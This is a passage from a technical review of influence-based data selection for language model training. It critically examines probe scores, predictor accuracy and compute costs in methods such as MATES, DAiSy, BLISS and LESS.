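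The reported errors are larger than the gaps between the averages. Yu and colleagues report an error of 1.3 or 1.4 points beside each average, which is close to the typical standard error of a single task. An average over nine tasks should be more precise. If the nine errors are independent, the standard error is about 0.45 points for each average and about 0.64 for the difference between two. The lead of 0.8 is then only about one and a quarter standard errors. The real uncertainty may be smaller because all three models answered the same questions, but none of these figures include the variation due to which documents happened to be drawn. The probe scores beat DsDm on seven of the nine tasks in both columns, which is mild evidence in their favor. The 0.2-point difference between probed and predicted scores is well within the error.

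Yu and colleagues mention two possible causes for probing's advantage over DsDm, if that advantage is real. Probing uses the current model rather than a different one, and it takes an actual step rather than approximating the step's effect. The experiment does not separate these causes. A gradient estimate from the same checkpoint would have shown whether taking the actual step was worth the effort.

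Yu and colleagues also compared the reference tasks in a similar final stage from step 50,000. Overall average accuracy was nearly equal, at 46.0 per cent for documents chosen with FLAN, 45.9 with LAMBADA, 45.8 with plain-text ARC-Easy and 45.5 with multiple-choice ARC-Easy. They conclude that probing works with many references, and add that using ARC-Easy helped on ARC-Easy itself. The evidence for the second claim is weak. Accuracy on ARC-Easy was 42.4 and 43.0 per cent with its own two versions as the reference, 42.2 with LAMBADA and 45.1 with FLAN, each with a standard error of one point. The declines on other tasks were clearer. Accuracy with FLAN was 2.9 points lower than with LAMBADA on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and 1.4 points lower on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), and both gaps are about twice their standard error. The choice of reference may therefore improve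 some abilities and weaken others while hardly changing the average.

### Probing for programming ability

Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection for Code Large Language Models*, applied the probe to code. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of source code and saved a checkpoint every five billion tokens. Programming benchmarks usually run the model's programs and report pass@1, the share of problems solved on the first attempt. They instead measured the loss on reference solutions, with at most 200 problems per task, because running programs after each of thousands of probes would be slow and pass@1 is as coarse as accuracy. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they had a larger model write the solutions and left out problems that seemed too hard.

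They first checked that this validation loss follows real performance. The table gives the Spearman correlation between performance and three kinds of loss over the 20 checkpoints. Performance means pass@1 for HumanEval and MBPP, and the share of correct or exactly matching answers for the other tasks. A positive number means that lower loss goes with better performance.

| Task | Validation loss | Training loss | Loss on held-out code |
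|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| HumanEval, Java | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| HumanEval, C++ | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| MBPP | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| CrossCodeEval (code completion) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Bird-SQL (database queries) | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| DS-1000 (data science) | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that validation loss is a reliable substitute for running the benchmarks, which is probably true for following one training run. But training loss, which isn't tied to any particular task, did almost as well, with correlations only 0.01 to 0.07 lower. Most of the agreement must therefore come from the model improving at everything as it trained. The low figures for held-out code are puzzling, since training loss and held-out loss should fall together on a single pass over fresh data.

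In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues tested the scores themselves. They took 20,000 samples the model had not seen, 2,000 in each of ten languages, and probed them at the final checkpoint. For each task, they continued training the model on the better-scoring half and, separately, on the worse-scoring half. They repeated the whole experiment five times, from probing to evaluation. Training on the better-scoring half generally gave better results on most of the tasks. The repetitions make this stronger evidence than the single comparison in *MATES*. The experiment also measured benchmark performance, which the correlations across checkpoints could not do.

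The test was also easy. It compared the best half with the worst half, a wider contrast than the one a developer faces, between the best half and a random selection. The validation sets consisted of benchmark problems, so the probes favored samples that helped with some of the same questions used in the final test. The extra training was also brief. The 10,000 samples amount to about 20 steps if Xing and colleagues kept the batch size of 512 from *MATES*, whose settings they say they followed.

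### How scores differ between programming tasks

Scores for the Python, Java and C++ versions of HumanEval, which pose the same problems in different languages, had correlations above 0.50 with one another. Sharing a language mattered much less. Xing and colleagues found no notable positive correlation between scores for HumanEval in Python, MBPP, DS-1000 and CrossCodeEval, which are all Python tasks in this study. DS-1000 scores correlated negatively with scores for the three HumanEval sets (−0.11, −0.38 and −0.26), so a sample that helped with short self-contained functions tended to hurt with data science.

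Weak correlations can also come from noisy scores. The HumanEval scores can't be mostly noise, because they agree with each other and a correlation of −0.38 over 20,000 samples is too strong to be due to chance. The MBPP and CrossCodeEval scores didn't agree with any others, so they could be mostly noise. Different code may help on these two benchmarks, or the probes may have been too imprecise to show which code helps.

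Surprisingly, files in the same language as the task had the lowest average scores on HumanEval's C++ problems, HumanEval's Python problems and Bird-SQL. On the C++ problems, C++ files averaged −0.00026, while the highest average of the ten languages, 0.00001, belonged to grammar files for ANTLR, a tool that generates parsers. But same-language files also had the widest spread of scores in all three cases. The standard deviation for C++ files was 0.0010, about four times the size of their average, so many of them scored well above zero.

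Xing and colleagues infer that adding more code in the target language is inefficient unless one filters it carefully. The wide spread supports the advice to filter. The low averages are weaker evidence against same-language code, because overshooting could produce the same pattern. A C++ file moves the model further in directions that affect C++ problems, for better or worse, and a larger move overshoots more. Of the paper's 40 averages, which cover ten languages and four tasks, 35 are below zero, which again suggests that the single-document step generally lowers scores.

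### Comparison with other quality filters

Developers already filter code using signals that take less compute than probing. Two examples are perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and ratings from a large language model. Xing and colleagues computed both for their 20,000 samples and compared them with the probe scores.

For most tasks, samples with low or high perplexity had somewhat better scores than those in between, most clearly for HumanEval in Java. As perplexity increased, scores for DS-1000 rose and then fell, while those for MBPP rose steadily. The differences were small in every case. When Xing and colleagues grouped the samples by perplexity, most of the group averages lay between −0.0004 and 0. If a task's scores have a standard deviation of 0.001, differences between group averages in that range can explain at most about 4 per cent of the variance.

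GPT-4o rated the educational value of each sample from 1 to 5, and up to 90 per cent of the samples received a 1 or a 2. The average probe score fell as the rating rose from 1 to 4, except on HumanEval in Java, where it rose. Most of these averages lay between −0.0003 and −0.0002, so the ratings predicted even less of the variation than perplexity did.

Xing and colleagues conclude from the low overlap that the usual filters are poor at finding beneficial code, which follows only if the probe score is the right measure of benefit. A clear, well-explained program might barely reduce the loss after one step but help the model more in the long run, or the high ratings might be wrong. The low overlap does show that probing adds information that the usual filters, which need less compute, don't provide. Finding out which information makes a better model requires training on the different selections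 and comparing the results.

### One-Step-Train and its check against retraining

Jing and colleagues use probes to choose fine-tuning data, a method they call One-Step-Train. Their pool held 351,157 mathematics problems, presented as images, with step-by-step solutions written by another model. They probed the examples with a small one-billion-parameter model and trained larger models on the best-scoring ones.

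The theoretical standard for the method is the leave-one-out effect, the change in loss when the model is retrained without one example. Jing and colleagues checked the method against this standard on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using a linear model and 55,000 training examples. They first retrained the model without each of the 200 most influential examples in turn and found that the influence function closely predicted the change in loss. They then compared the one-step scores with the influence function over the full set. The two methods agreed far more often than chance on which examples ranked at the top and which at the bottom.

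This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because no one-step score was compared with an actual retraining result. The retraining covered only 200 extreme examples, less than half of one per cent of the data, for which the influence function is easiest to verify. The second comparison counts how many examples two selections share, which is little evidence about the order within them. The overlap also rises to 100 per cent as the selections grow to include everything, so only the results for small selections are informative. Above all, the model was linear, the case in which influence functions are most reliable, so a match on MNIST doesn't show that probes of a language model halfway through pretraining are accurate.

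The training results are more relevant to practice. On an internal test of 500 questions, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 60.5 after one pass over all the data, 65.5 after one pass over the best half, and 62.9 after one pass over the best fifth. About two and a half passes over the best fifth raised the score to 69.3, so repetition accounted for much of the gain over training on all the data. Jing and colleagues did not report repeated passes over random examples on this test. Filtering by a large model's judgment of the solutions gave 63.7. The best half scored 1.8 points higher than this filter, but that difference is smaller than the sampling error with 500 questions.

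Jing and colleagues compared the best-scoring fifth of the data with a random fifth on four public benchmarks. The best-scoring fifth did better by 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4 points for models with two, four and eight billion parameters. Each gap is about as large as its sampling error, but all three favor the best-scoring fifth. Training on the full data left each model worse than before, so the probes may have helped mainly by removing bad solutions. Machine-written fine-tuning data contains more such errors than web text that developers have already cleaned.

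### What a probe cannot show

A probe tests each document alone. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that *MATES* treats documents as independent when it adds up their scores. Their later study of group effects contradicts this assumption. Jing and colleagues warn that picking the highest-scoring documents one by one can produce a selection that lacks variety.

The score is also an average over a limited number of reference examples. Suppose that the loss changes from one training step have a standard deviation of 0.01 across individual examples. The average then has a standard error of about 0.0003 over 1,024 examples, 0.0007 over 200, and 0.001 over 100. Some of this error is common to all documents and cancels in a ranking. The rest raises the scores of documents that happen to suit the chosen examples. In the code study, where average scores were around 0.0001, a different sample of problems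 might have changed the order of many documents.

Rounding also adds noise. Jing and colleagues ran their probes in bfloat16, a number format that stores only about two or three significant digits, using plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0000001. Near a weight of 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A gradient entry would have to exceed about 600 to change such a weight, since a smaller step would round back to the old value, and typical entries are far smaller. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights and rounds it for each evaluation. In that case, a step changes only the rounded weights whose precise values were already very close to a rounding boundary. These few scattered changes only roughly follow the gradient, so part of the measured change in loss depends on which weights happened to be near a boundary.

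A longer step makes the signal larger relative to the rounding error but also increases overshooting. *MATES* used a learning rate of 0.001 and had large scores that could be reproduced from batches of 16, so rounding was not a serious problem, but its high share of negative scores suggests that overshooting may have been. Jing and colleagues took steps so short that overshooting hardly matters, which leaves their scores more exposed to rounding. The code study lies between the two, with a training learning rate of 0.0001 and scores about a hundred times smaller than those in *MATES*. A researcher can estimate the rounding noise by repeating a few hundred probes in 32-bit arithmetic and comparing the new scores with the originals. If the scores of two documents differ by less than the typical discrepancy between the original and repeated scores, the probe has not established which document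 is better.

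## The cost of probing and the models that predict its result

A probe has two expensive parts, the training step on the document and the measurement of the reference loss afterwards. Running text forward through a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many. A training step therefore costs about six operations per parameter and token, and an evaluation costs two. For a model with $N$ parameters, a document of $d$ tokens and a reference set of $r$ tokens, one probe costs

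$$6Nd + 2Nr$$

The loss before the training step needs measuring only once per checkpoint, so it adds almost no computation. Evaluating the model after the step takes more computation than the step itself whenever the reference set has more than three times as many tokens as the document, which it usually does. When Fan and Jaggi re-ran *MATES* as a baseline for *DAiSy*, their reference set had 153,600 tokens. Evaluating the model on it takes 25 times as many operations as a training step on a 2,048-token sequence.

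Probes with a smaller reference set take less computation but give noisier results. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many examples and nearly four times as much computation.

### The bill for 160,000 probes

Yu and colleagues report that each probe of their one-billion-parameter model took about 2.5 seconds on one GPU. Their budget of 160,000 probes comes to about 14 hours on eight GPUs, or 111 GPU-hours. Pretraining took 768 GPU-hours, so probing added about 14 per cent to the training time.

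Probing looks much less demanding when measured in operations. Yu and colleagues put it at $0.83 \times 10^{19}$ operations, 4.1 per cent of the total for training and selection together. Over 160,000 probes, that is about 52 trillion operations each. The training step on a 1,024-token document takes 6 trillion of these. The other 46 trillion would be enough for an evaluation on about 23,000 tokens, or 22 for each of the 1,024 reference examples.

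That seems too few, since a LAMBADA passage usually runs to several sentences. At the speed they reached during pretraining, the GPUs could do about 160 trillion operations in 2.5 seconds, enough for about 75 tokens per example. The published operation count may therefore be about three times too low. Alternatively, probes may use the hardware inefficiently. Hao and colleagues point out that a probe needs the gradient of a single document, so enlarging the batch can't speed it up as it can in ordinary training. Either way, GPU-hours are a safer guide than operation counts to the resources probing requires.

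### Why developers cannot probe every document

*MATES* keeps a fifth of the documents it considers, so a run of 25 billion tokens needs a pool of about 125 billion, or about 122 million sequences of 1,024 tokens. Probing them all at 2.5 seconds each would take about 85,000 GPU-hours, 110 times as many as the pretraining run. On eight GPUs it would take more than 14 months, and each document would still have a score from only one checkpoint.

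A larger model doesn't change this ratio. If the pool has $k$ times as many tokens as the training run, then

$$\frac{\text{operations to probe the pool}}{\text{operations to train}} = k\left(1 + \frac{r}{3d}\right)$$

The ratio of probing compute to training compute doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because a larger model increases both in the same proportion. With a fivefold pool and 23,000 reference tokens, the ratio is about 42. Even if evaluation took no compute, the ratio would still be 5, because every candidate needs a forward and a backward pass.

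Yu and colleagues applied one such method, LESS, to a whole pool. LESS compares each candidate's gradient with the gradient of the reference loss. For the 410-million-parameter model, this took $240 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about 38 times as many as pretraining, whereas all of the selection work in *MATES* took $1.76 \times 10^{19}$. They did not attempt LESS for the larger model.

Exact probing is more practical for small pools. Probing the 351,157 fine-tuning examples that Jing and colleagues used would take about 244 GPU-hours at 2.5 seconds each. Xing and colleagues likewise think exact probe scores are already worth the compute for fine-tuning.

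### A small model that predicts probe scores

For pretraining, Yu and colleagues rely on predicted scores. Their predictor, the *influence model*, is based on BERT-base, a language model from 2018 with about 110 million parameters that turns a text into vectors rather than continuing it. BERT produces one vector per token, and the influence model averages these into a single vector $h$. Because BERT reads at most 512 tokens, each 1,024-token document goes through in two halves, and the model averages the results. The predicted score is

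$$\hat{s}(z) = w \cdot h(z)$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, one for each entry of $h$. Training adjusts both $w$ and BERT's own parameters to minimize the squared difference between predicted and probed scores, after normalizing the probed scores to a standard scale. It makes five passes over 90 per cent of the probed documents and keeps the remaining 10 per cent for testing. At step 10,000 the influence model starts from the published BERT, and in later rounds it starts from its own previous version.

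The influence model then scores the whole pool to select data for the next 10,000 steps. *MATES* divides each predicted score by a temperature $\tau$, adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution, and keeps the fifth of the documents with the largest sums. This is equivalent to drawing documents one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\hat{s}(z)/\tau}$. A document whose predicted score is one unit higher than another's is 2.7 times as likely to come up in any given draw at the default temperature of 1, and 1.6 times as likely at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the method always takes the top fifth. Yu and colleagues use random draws to keep the selection varied, and a temperature of 1 gave better benchmark results than 0 or 2.

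The table shows how the operations divide between training and selection.

| Share of all operations | 410M model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 78.3% | 88.5% |
| Probing | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Training the influence model | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Scoring the pool | 18.0% | 7.3% |

Scoring the pool takes more computation than probing. BERT needs several hundred times fewer operations per document than a probe, but there are far more documents to score. Scoring takes $1.46 \times 10^{19}$ operations in both columns because it doesn't depend on the model in training, so its share falls as that model grows. Probing keeps a similar share because a probe needs more operations as training does. Yu, Peng and colleagues report the same pattern in their later study of group effects. Probing took 3.2 per cent of operations for a model with 412 million parameters and 3.9 per cent for one with 1.4 billion,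 while the share for scoring fell from 8.5 to 2.5 per cent.

The overhead is again higher when measured in time. Hao and colleagues timed the selection stage of *MATES* at 18.0 hours for the 410-million-parameter model and 30.3 hours for the larger one, which would extend the two-day and four-day pretraining runs by about 38 and 32 per cent. The delay can be shorter in practice because other machines can share the scoring and probing. But the extra GPU-hours could also be used to train longer on random documents, so selection is worthwhile only if it gives better results than that.

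### How accurate the predictions are

The influence model's predictions had a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with the actual scores of held-out probed documents at step 40,000. Yu and colleagues also tested influence models that they never refreshed, fitted to scores from step 10,000 or step 50,000 of a model trained on random data. The correlation between these models' predictions and the scores in the *MATES* run stayed below 0.5 throughout. The test sets in later rounds had 2,000 documents, so sampling error can't explain such a gap. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the predictors' age, because the unrefreshed ones also learned from a model with different training data.

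If predicted and probed scores both roughly follow a bell curve, the correlation between them is close to the fraction of the possible gain in average probe score achieved by selecting the documents with the highest predictions. At a correlation of 0.7, selecting by prediction achieves about 70 per cent of the gain from probing the entire pool. It takes about 243 GPU-hours, going by Hao and colleagues' timing on eight GPUs, instead of 85,000.

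Several things affected accuracy:

- **Starting point.** An influence model that continued from its step-30,000 version needed less than half as many new labels as one that started again from the published BERT.
- **Size.** Larger influence models were generally more accurate, up to BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base. At that point accuracy may have stopped improving with the labels available.
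- **Spread of the scores.** Predictions tended to be better for reference tasks on which documents differed more. Yu and colleagues suggest that varied scores give the influence model more to learn from. A wider spread would also make the noise in each probe matter less.

More labels would probably help with the rarest and most informative documents, but Yu, Peng and colleagues say that sampling many more would take too much compute, since each label requires a real training step. Instead, they use a first influence model to make predictions for a larger pool, then probe mainly the documents it places near the top or bottom, where selection decisions matter most. This extra round took less than half a per cent of operations. However, a document that the first model wrongly places in the middle is likely to be missed again.

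### Why prediction failed for code

Xing and colleagues applied the *MATES* procedure to source code and got far worse predictions. After every 20 billion tokens of training, they probed 20,000 samples, fitted a predictor and used it to choose the next 20 billion tokens. Their predictor was RoBERTa-base, which is closely related to BERT and about the same size. With 20,000 samples, the Spearman correlation between its predictions and the probed scores never exceeded 0.1624. With 80,000 samples at the final checkpoint, the correlation was 0.1634.

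By the bell-curve estimate, a correlation of 0.16 captures only about a sixth of the possible gain, so it is unsurprising that training on the selected code did no better overall than training on a random selection. The reference examples had again come from the benchmarks used in the final test, and even that did not produce a gain. The result is stronger evidence against the predictor than against probing, since the same study found that samples with high probed scores generally helped.

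Xing and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure: code generation is complex and specialized, a sample's score varies widely between programming tasks, and small models have too little capacity to capture what determines the score. Capacity alone cannot explain the difference from *MATES*, where a model of about the same size reached 0.7. The variation between tasks is a more promising explanation. If a sample helps with short functions and hurts with data science, averaging its scores across tasks cancels much of the signal. Training a separate predictor for each task would test this explanation.

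Noise in the labels also seems unlikely to explain why RoBERTa could not predict the probe scores from the code. Scores for the same samples after 80 and 100 billion tokens had a correlation of 0.69, and random errors would not correlate across checkpoints. RoBERTa may have failed because it learned mostly from English prose. A program's usefulness may depend on details of its logic that such a model represents poorly, whereas it can easily distinguish a story from a list of products. Xing and colleagues recommend trying larger or more specialized predictors, and a model pretrained on code would be an obvious candidate.

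The 0.7 correlation in *MATES* comes from one web corpus and one word-prediction task, so it is not a general property of probe scores. Anyone who applies the method to a new kind of text should measure the correlation on held-out probes before scoring the pool. The measurement takes only a few thousand extra probes.

### More than half the budget on a small model

Fan and Jaggi measured the GPU time *MATES* needed to train a model with 124 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of filtered web text. Training on random documents took 28.8 GPU-hours. *MATES* took 76.80, of which 42.94, or 56 per cent, went on selection, which consists of probing, fitting the influence model and scoring the pool. In a variant that started selecting at step 32,000 instead of step 2,500, selection took 37.0 of 66.5 GPU-hours, also 56 per cent. By comparison, selection used 11.5 per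 cent of operations for the one-billion-parameter model in the original study.

Part of the difference comes from the units. In the original one-billion-parameter setting, Hao and colleagues' timing implies that selection took about 24 per cent of the combined training and selection time, already twice its share of operations.

Most of the rest comes from the size of the main model. In Fan and Jaggi's run, the first round of selection used 80,000 probes and took 9.01 GPU-hours, while later rounds used 20,000 probes and took about 4.7. The extra 60,000 probes and their fitting therefore took about 4.3 GPU-hours. At that rate, probing and fitting took about 1.4 GPU-hours of each later round, which leaves about 3.3 for scoring the pool. Over eight rounds, scoring took roughly 26 GPU-hours, and probing and fitting took 16.

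Scoring the pool took almost as long as training on random documents, as one would expect when BERT is nearly as large as the model it selects data for. In the original study, scoring took 8.3 per cent as many operations as pretraining a one-billion-parameter model. For a model one eighth of the size, the same scoring would take about 67 per cent as many operations as pretraining, and somewhat more if selection covered nearly the whole run instead of four-fifths of it.

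Fan and Jaggi's share was probably higher because they used a larger reference set, so each probe took more compute relative to a training step. They probed at nearly the same rate as the original study, making 220,000 probes, or about 6.5 per million training tokens, compared with about 6.4.

Probing and scoring add a smaller share of computation when the model is large. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, 160,000 probes with the same reference set as in *MATES* would add between 0.01 and 0.03 per cent to the operations, and scoring a fivefold pool with BERT would add about 0.1 per cent. The developer could then collect many more labels or use a much larger influence model without adding much to the total. In practice, though, a model of that size occupies many GPUs at once, and a step on a single document would leave most of them idle much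 of the time. It is also unknown how many probes such a long run would need. None of these studies has probed a model with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

### Collecting labels during ordinary training

Fan and Jaggi's *DAiSy* uses no separate probes. Training already computes gradients for every document it uses, so *DAiSy* gets a first-order estimate of each document's influence from the ordinary backward pass, with little extra computation. These estimates replace probe scores as labels. In one run with the 124-million-parameter model, *DAiSy* labeled 13.1 million documents, about 60 times as many as the *MATES* re-run probed.

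Their scorer is much simpler than BERT. Before training, a multilingual encoder called XLM-RoBERTa-base converts each document into 768 numbers, which never change afterwards. The document's score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. At each training step, the scorer ranks a window of candidates containing 2 to 64 times as many tokens as the batch needs, and the highest-ranked documents go into the batch.

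The raw estimates contain extreme values. The most extreme document in a training step could account for about 15 per cent of the variance, enough to distort a linear fit. *DAiSy* therefore keeps only each document's rank among the $n$ labeled documents in the batch and converts the rank into a position on the bell curve:

$$q(x) = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\text{rank}(x) - \frac{1}{2}}{n}\right)$$

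Here $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the value below which a given share of a standard normal distribution lies. In a batch of 100 documents, the highest-ranked one gets 2.58, however extreme its raw estimate, and the middle-ranked ones get values close to 0.

The weights come from ridge regression, which fits a line by least squares with a penalty on large weights. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers for document $x$, with a 1 added for the constant, the solution is

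$$w = (A + pI)^{-1} b, \qquad A = \sum_s \gamma^{\,t-s} \sum_x \phi(x)\phi(x)^\top, \qquad b = \sum_s \gamma^{\,t-s} \sum_x q(x)\,\phi(x)$$

The outer sums run over past labeled steps $s$ up to the current one, $t$, and $p$ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor $\gamma$ makes older labels count for less. At the default of 0.999, a label loses half its weight after about 690 labeled steps, or about 2,800 training steps, since *DAiSy* labels every fourth step. *DAiSy* solves for new weights every ten steps, while *MATES* refits every 10,000.

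Fan and Jaggi estimate the overhead at about 5.6 per cent of training operations. Computing labels adds 19.9 per cent to a labeled step, or 5.0 per cent averaged over four steps. The reference gradient, which *DAiSy* recomputes every 200 steps, adds another 0.6 per cent. Scoring a candidate takes 769 multiplications, which adds almost nothing to the total.

The measured time rose by more than that. With windows of 2 to 64, *DAiSy* took 32.6 to 43.4 GPU-hours, or 13 to 51 per cent more than training on random documents. Part of the extra time goes to reading the stored numbers for all the candidates, which involves hardly any arithmetic. The overhead was smaller for a 720-million-parameter model, at 6 to 12 per cent with windows of 4 to 64.

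These figures also exclude the time needed to encode the corpus beforehand. XLM-RoBERTa-base has about as many layers and uses about as much arithmetic per token as BERT-base, so encoding a full document should take about as long as scoring it in *MATES*. For a window of 4, encoding would add about 21 GPU-hours, raising the total for *DAiSy* from 33.7 to about 55, still well below the 76.80 for *MATES*. For a window of 64, encoding that many fresh documents would take over 300 GPU-hours, more than ten times the training run. Encoding only the beginning of each document would reduce this, and later runs on the same corpus can reuse the stored encodings. The low overhead therefore applies more to a developer who trains many models on one corpus than to a single small run.

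*DAiSy* also has a weakness that random probing avoids, because once selection begins, its labels come only from documents that the scorer has already selected. If a rarely selected kind of text becomes useful later in training, few new labels will reflect the change. *MATES* labels a random sample in each round, so its labels still cover the kinds of text that its scorer has been rejecting.

Even so, Fan and Jaggi's measurements support using labels that take little compute to produce when the model is small. Given the 28.8 GPU-hours that ordinary training needs, *MATES* reached a higher loss on the target tasks than training on random documents. In their tests, *OPUS*, which scores candidates with gradients from the main model, took 7.3 times as long per step as ordinary training, even though it read only the first 512 tokens of each candidate.

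### Training a scorer through a small proxy

In *BLISS*, Hao and colleagues train a small *proxy* for the main model on weighted documents, and a separate scorer sets the weights. The method uses no probe scores or gradient labels from the main model. The proxy and the scorer each have 31 million parameters when the main model has 410 million, and 160 million when it has a billion. Both start from random parameters, whereas the influence model in *MATES* starts from pretrained BERT.

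The scorer gives each document $z_i$ in a batch a number $h(z_i)$ between 0 and 1, which determines its weight:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{h(z_i)}}{\sum_j e^{h(z_j)}}$$

Because the numbers lie between 0 and 1, no document can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. Training then alternates between the two models:

1. The proxy takes one or more steps on the weighted documents.
2. The method measures the proxy's loss on LAMBADA and estimates how that loss would change if the document weights changed.
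3. The scorer adjusts its parameters so that the new weights should lower the loss.

The proxy's loss includes an extra term that penalizes differences between its predictions and the main model's. Without this term, the scorer would learn what helps a small model early in training, which may differ from what helps the main model now. Hao and colleagues repeat the cycle 3,000 times per round on a 0.1 per cent sample of the candidates. The scorer then rates all the candidates, and the main model trains on the top fifth for 10,000 steps. At the start of each round, the proxy is reset to its initial state, while the scorer keeps what it has learned.

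*BLISS* saves few operations compared with *MATES*. Selection for the smaller model took $1.73 \times 10^{19}$ operations with *BLISS* and $1.76 \times 10^{19}$ with *MATES*. For the larger model, it took $1.86 \times 10^{19}$ and $2.30 \times 10^{19}$. Most of the operations again go to scoring the pool, which Hao and colleagues put at $1.53 \times 10^{19}$ for both models. That figure is probably too high for the smaller model, since its scorer has only a fifth as many parameters as the larger model's.

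The time savings are much larger. With *BLISS*, selection took 5.0 hours instead of 18.0 for the smaller model and 11.8 instead of 30.3 for the larger one. Hao and colleagues attribute this to avoiding single-document steps on the main model and using a proxy that can process documents in batches. But *BLISS* needs more memory. For the larger model, its peak was 74.5 gigabytes instead of 63.5.

A *BLISS* score is harder to check than a *MATES* prediction. Anyone can check a *MATES* prediction by probing the document, but a *BLISS* score reflects how a document's weight affects a different, smaller model over several steps, alongside other documents. Hao and colleagues tested whether this proxy is a good substitute for the main model by using it to set the proportions of seven broad sources, such as books and Wikipedia. For most sources, a proxy with 134 million parameters produced much the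 same proportions as a main model with 300 million. Agreement on seven sources is much easier to achieve than agreement on millions of documents, and the main model was only about twice the size of the proxy. A more demanding test would be to probe a few thousand documents on the main model and compare the resulting ranking with the scorer's. A low correlation would not prove the scorer wrong, because Hao and colleagues designed it to capture effects that a single step misses.

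## Estimates from gradients and forward passes

A direct probe has to measure the reference loss again after every document. Faster methods work from gradients, or from losses on the documents themselves. Nearly all of them approximate one expression:

$$\hat{s}(z) = g_R^\top M\, g_z$$

Here $g_z$ is the gradient of the document's loss and $g_R$ is the gradient of the reference loss. The matrix $M$ determines how far the document's gradient moves the parameters in each direction. Setting $M = H^{-1}$ gives the influence function, and $M = \eta I$ gives the first-order estimate of the probe score. Setting $M$ to Adam's preconditioner $P_t$ gives an estimate of the effect of an Adam step.

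Storing the document gradients is impractical. At two bytes per entry, a gradient of a one-billion-parameter model takes 2 gigabytes. Gradients for the 122 million candidates in a *MATES*-sized pool would fill 244 petabytes.

### Gradient products at saved checkpoints

The oldest of these methods for neural networks trained step by step is TracIn, which Garima and colleagues introduced in 2020. It replaces the loss changes in their idealized influence with gradient products at $c$ saved checkpoints:

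$$\hat{s}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{c} \eta_i\, g_R(\theta_i)^\top g_z(\theta_i)$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd call TracIn a dynamic estimator because it follows the training run. Static estimators, such as the influence function, use only the final model. TracIn leaves out the curvature and the optimizer. It needs a forward and a backward pass for each document at every checkpoint, and it sums the results over checkpoints. Only the term for the latest checkpoint is relevant for choosing the next batch of training data.

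Xia and colleagues adapted the idea to fine-tuning in 2024 with LESS. They train small added matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights, so each gradient has fewer entries, and rescale each training gradient as Adam would. They then compress it by random projection, which replaces its entries with a few thousand random mixtures of them. This preserves inner products on average. With 8,192 mixtures, the error is about 1 per cent of the product of the two gradients' lengths, so documents whose cosines with the reference gradient differ by less than about 0.01 may be ranked in the wrong order. Each compressed gradient takes 16 kilobytes, and the whole pool fits in 2 terabytes.

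LESS compares gradients by their cosine, because short texts tend to have longer gradients and would otherwise be selected too often. The cosine ignores gradient length, which affects the result of a probe. In the earlier two-parameter example, with a reference gradient of $(1, 1)$, documents A and B have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. Both have a cosine of 0.71 with the reference gradient, but one plain step on A lowers the loss by twice as much as one on B.

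### The inner product inside one layer

For documents that are already in a training batch, the first-order estimate needs hardly any extra work. A linear layer turns an input vector $a$ into an output by multiplying it by a weight matrix. The backward pass supplies a second vector $b$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient for the weights is the matrix $ab^\top$, in which each entry is one number from $a$ times one from $b$. For a second text with vectors $a'$ and $b'$, the inner product of the two gradient matrices is

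$$\langle ab^\top,\, a'b'^\top \rangle = (a^\top a')(b^\top b')$$

Suppose a document has $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (3, -1)$, and a reference example has $a' = (2, 1)$ and $b' = (1, 1)$. The gradient matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 6 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matching entries of the two matrices and adding the products gives $6 - 2 + 6 - 2 = 8$. The shortcut gives $4 \times 2 = 8$ without building either matrix. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the shortcut requires storing 8,192 numbers per text instead of 16.8 million. Adding the results for all the layers gives the inner product for the whole model.

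Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, call this the "ghost dot-product". They put the reference example in the same backward pass as the training batch, which produces all the vectors at once. Computing the scores added almost no time to training a small GPT-2 model. Computing a separate gradient for each document was more than 30 times slower.

Language models apply each layer at every token, so a document's gradient is a sum of such matrices, one per token. The shortcut then compares every position in one text with every position in the other, about a million pairs for two texts of 1,024 tokens. With long texts and narrow layers, this can take more arithmetic than building the gradient. If the reference gradient is already available as a matrix $G$, one can instead sum $a^\top G b$ over the document's tokens. This takes as many multiplications as a forward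 pass through the layer, or about a third of the layer's training arithmetic. In *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi estimate 19.9 per cent for a labeled step, which is of the same order.

The Shapley value in the title comes from game theory. It divides a joint result by averaging what each participant adds to every group it could join. Here the participants are the documents in a batch, and the result is the drop in reference loss after one step. To first order the documents' effects simply add up, so each Shapley value is $\eta\, g_R^\top g_z$. The second-order version subtracts half of an interaction with the whole batch:

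$$\eta\, g_R^\top g_z - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_z^\top H_R \sum_{j} g_j$$

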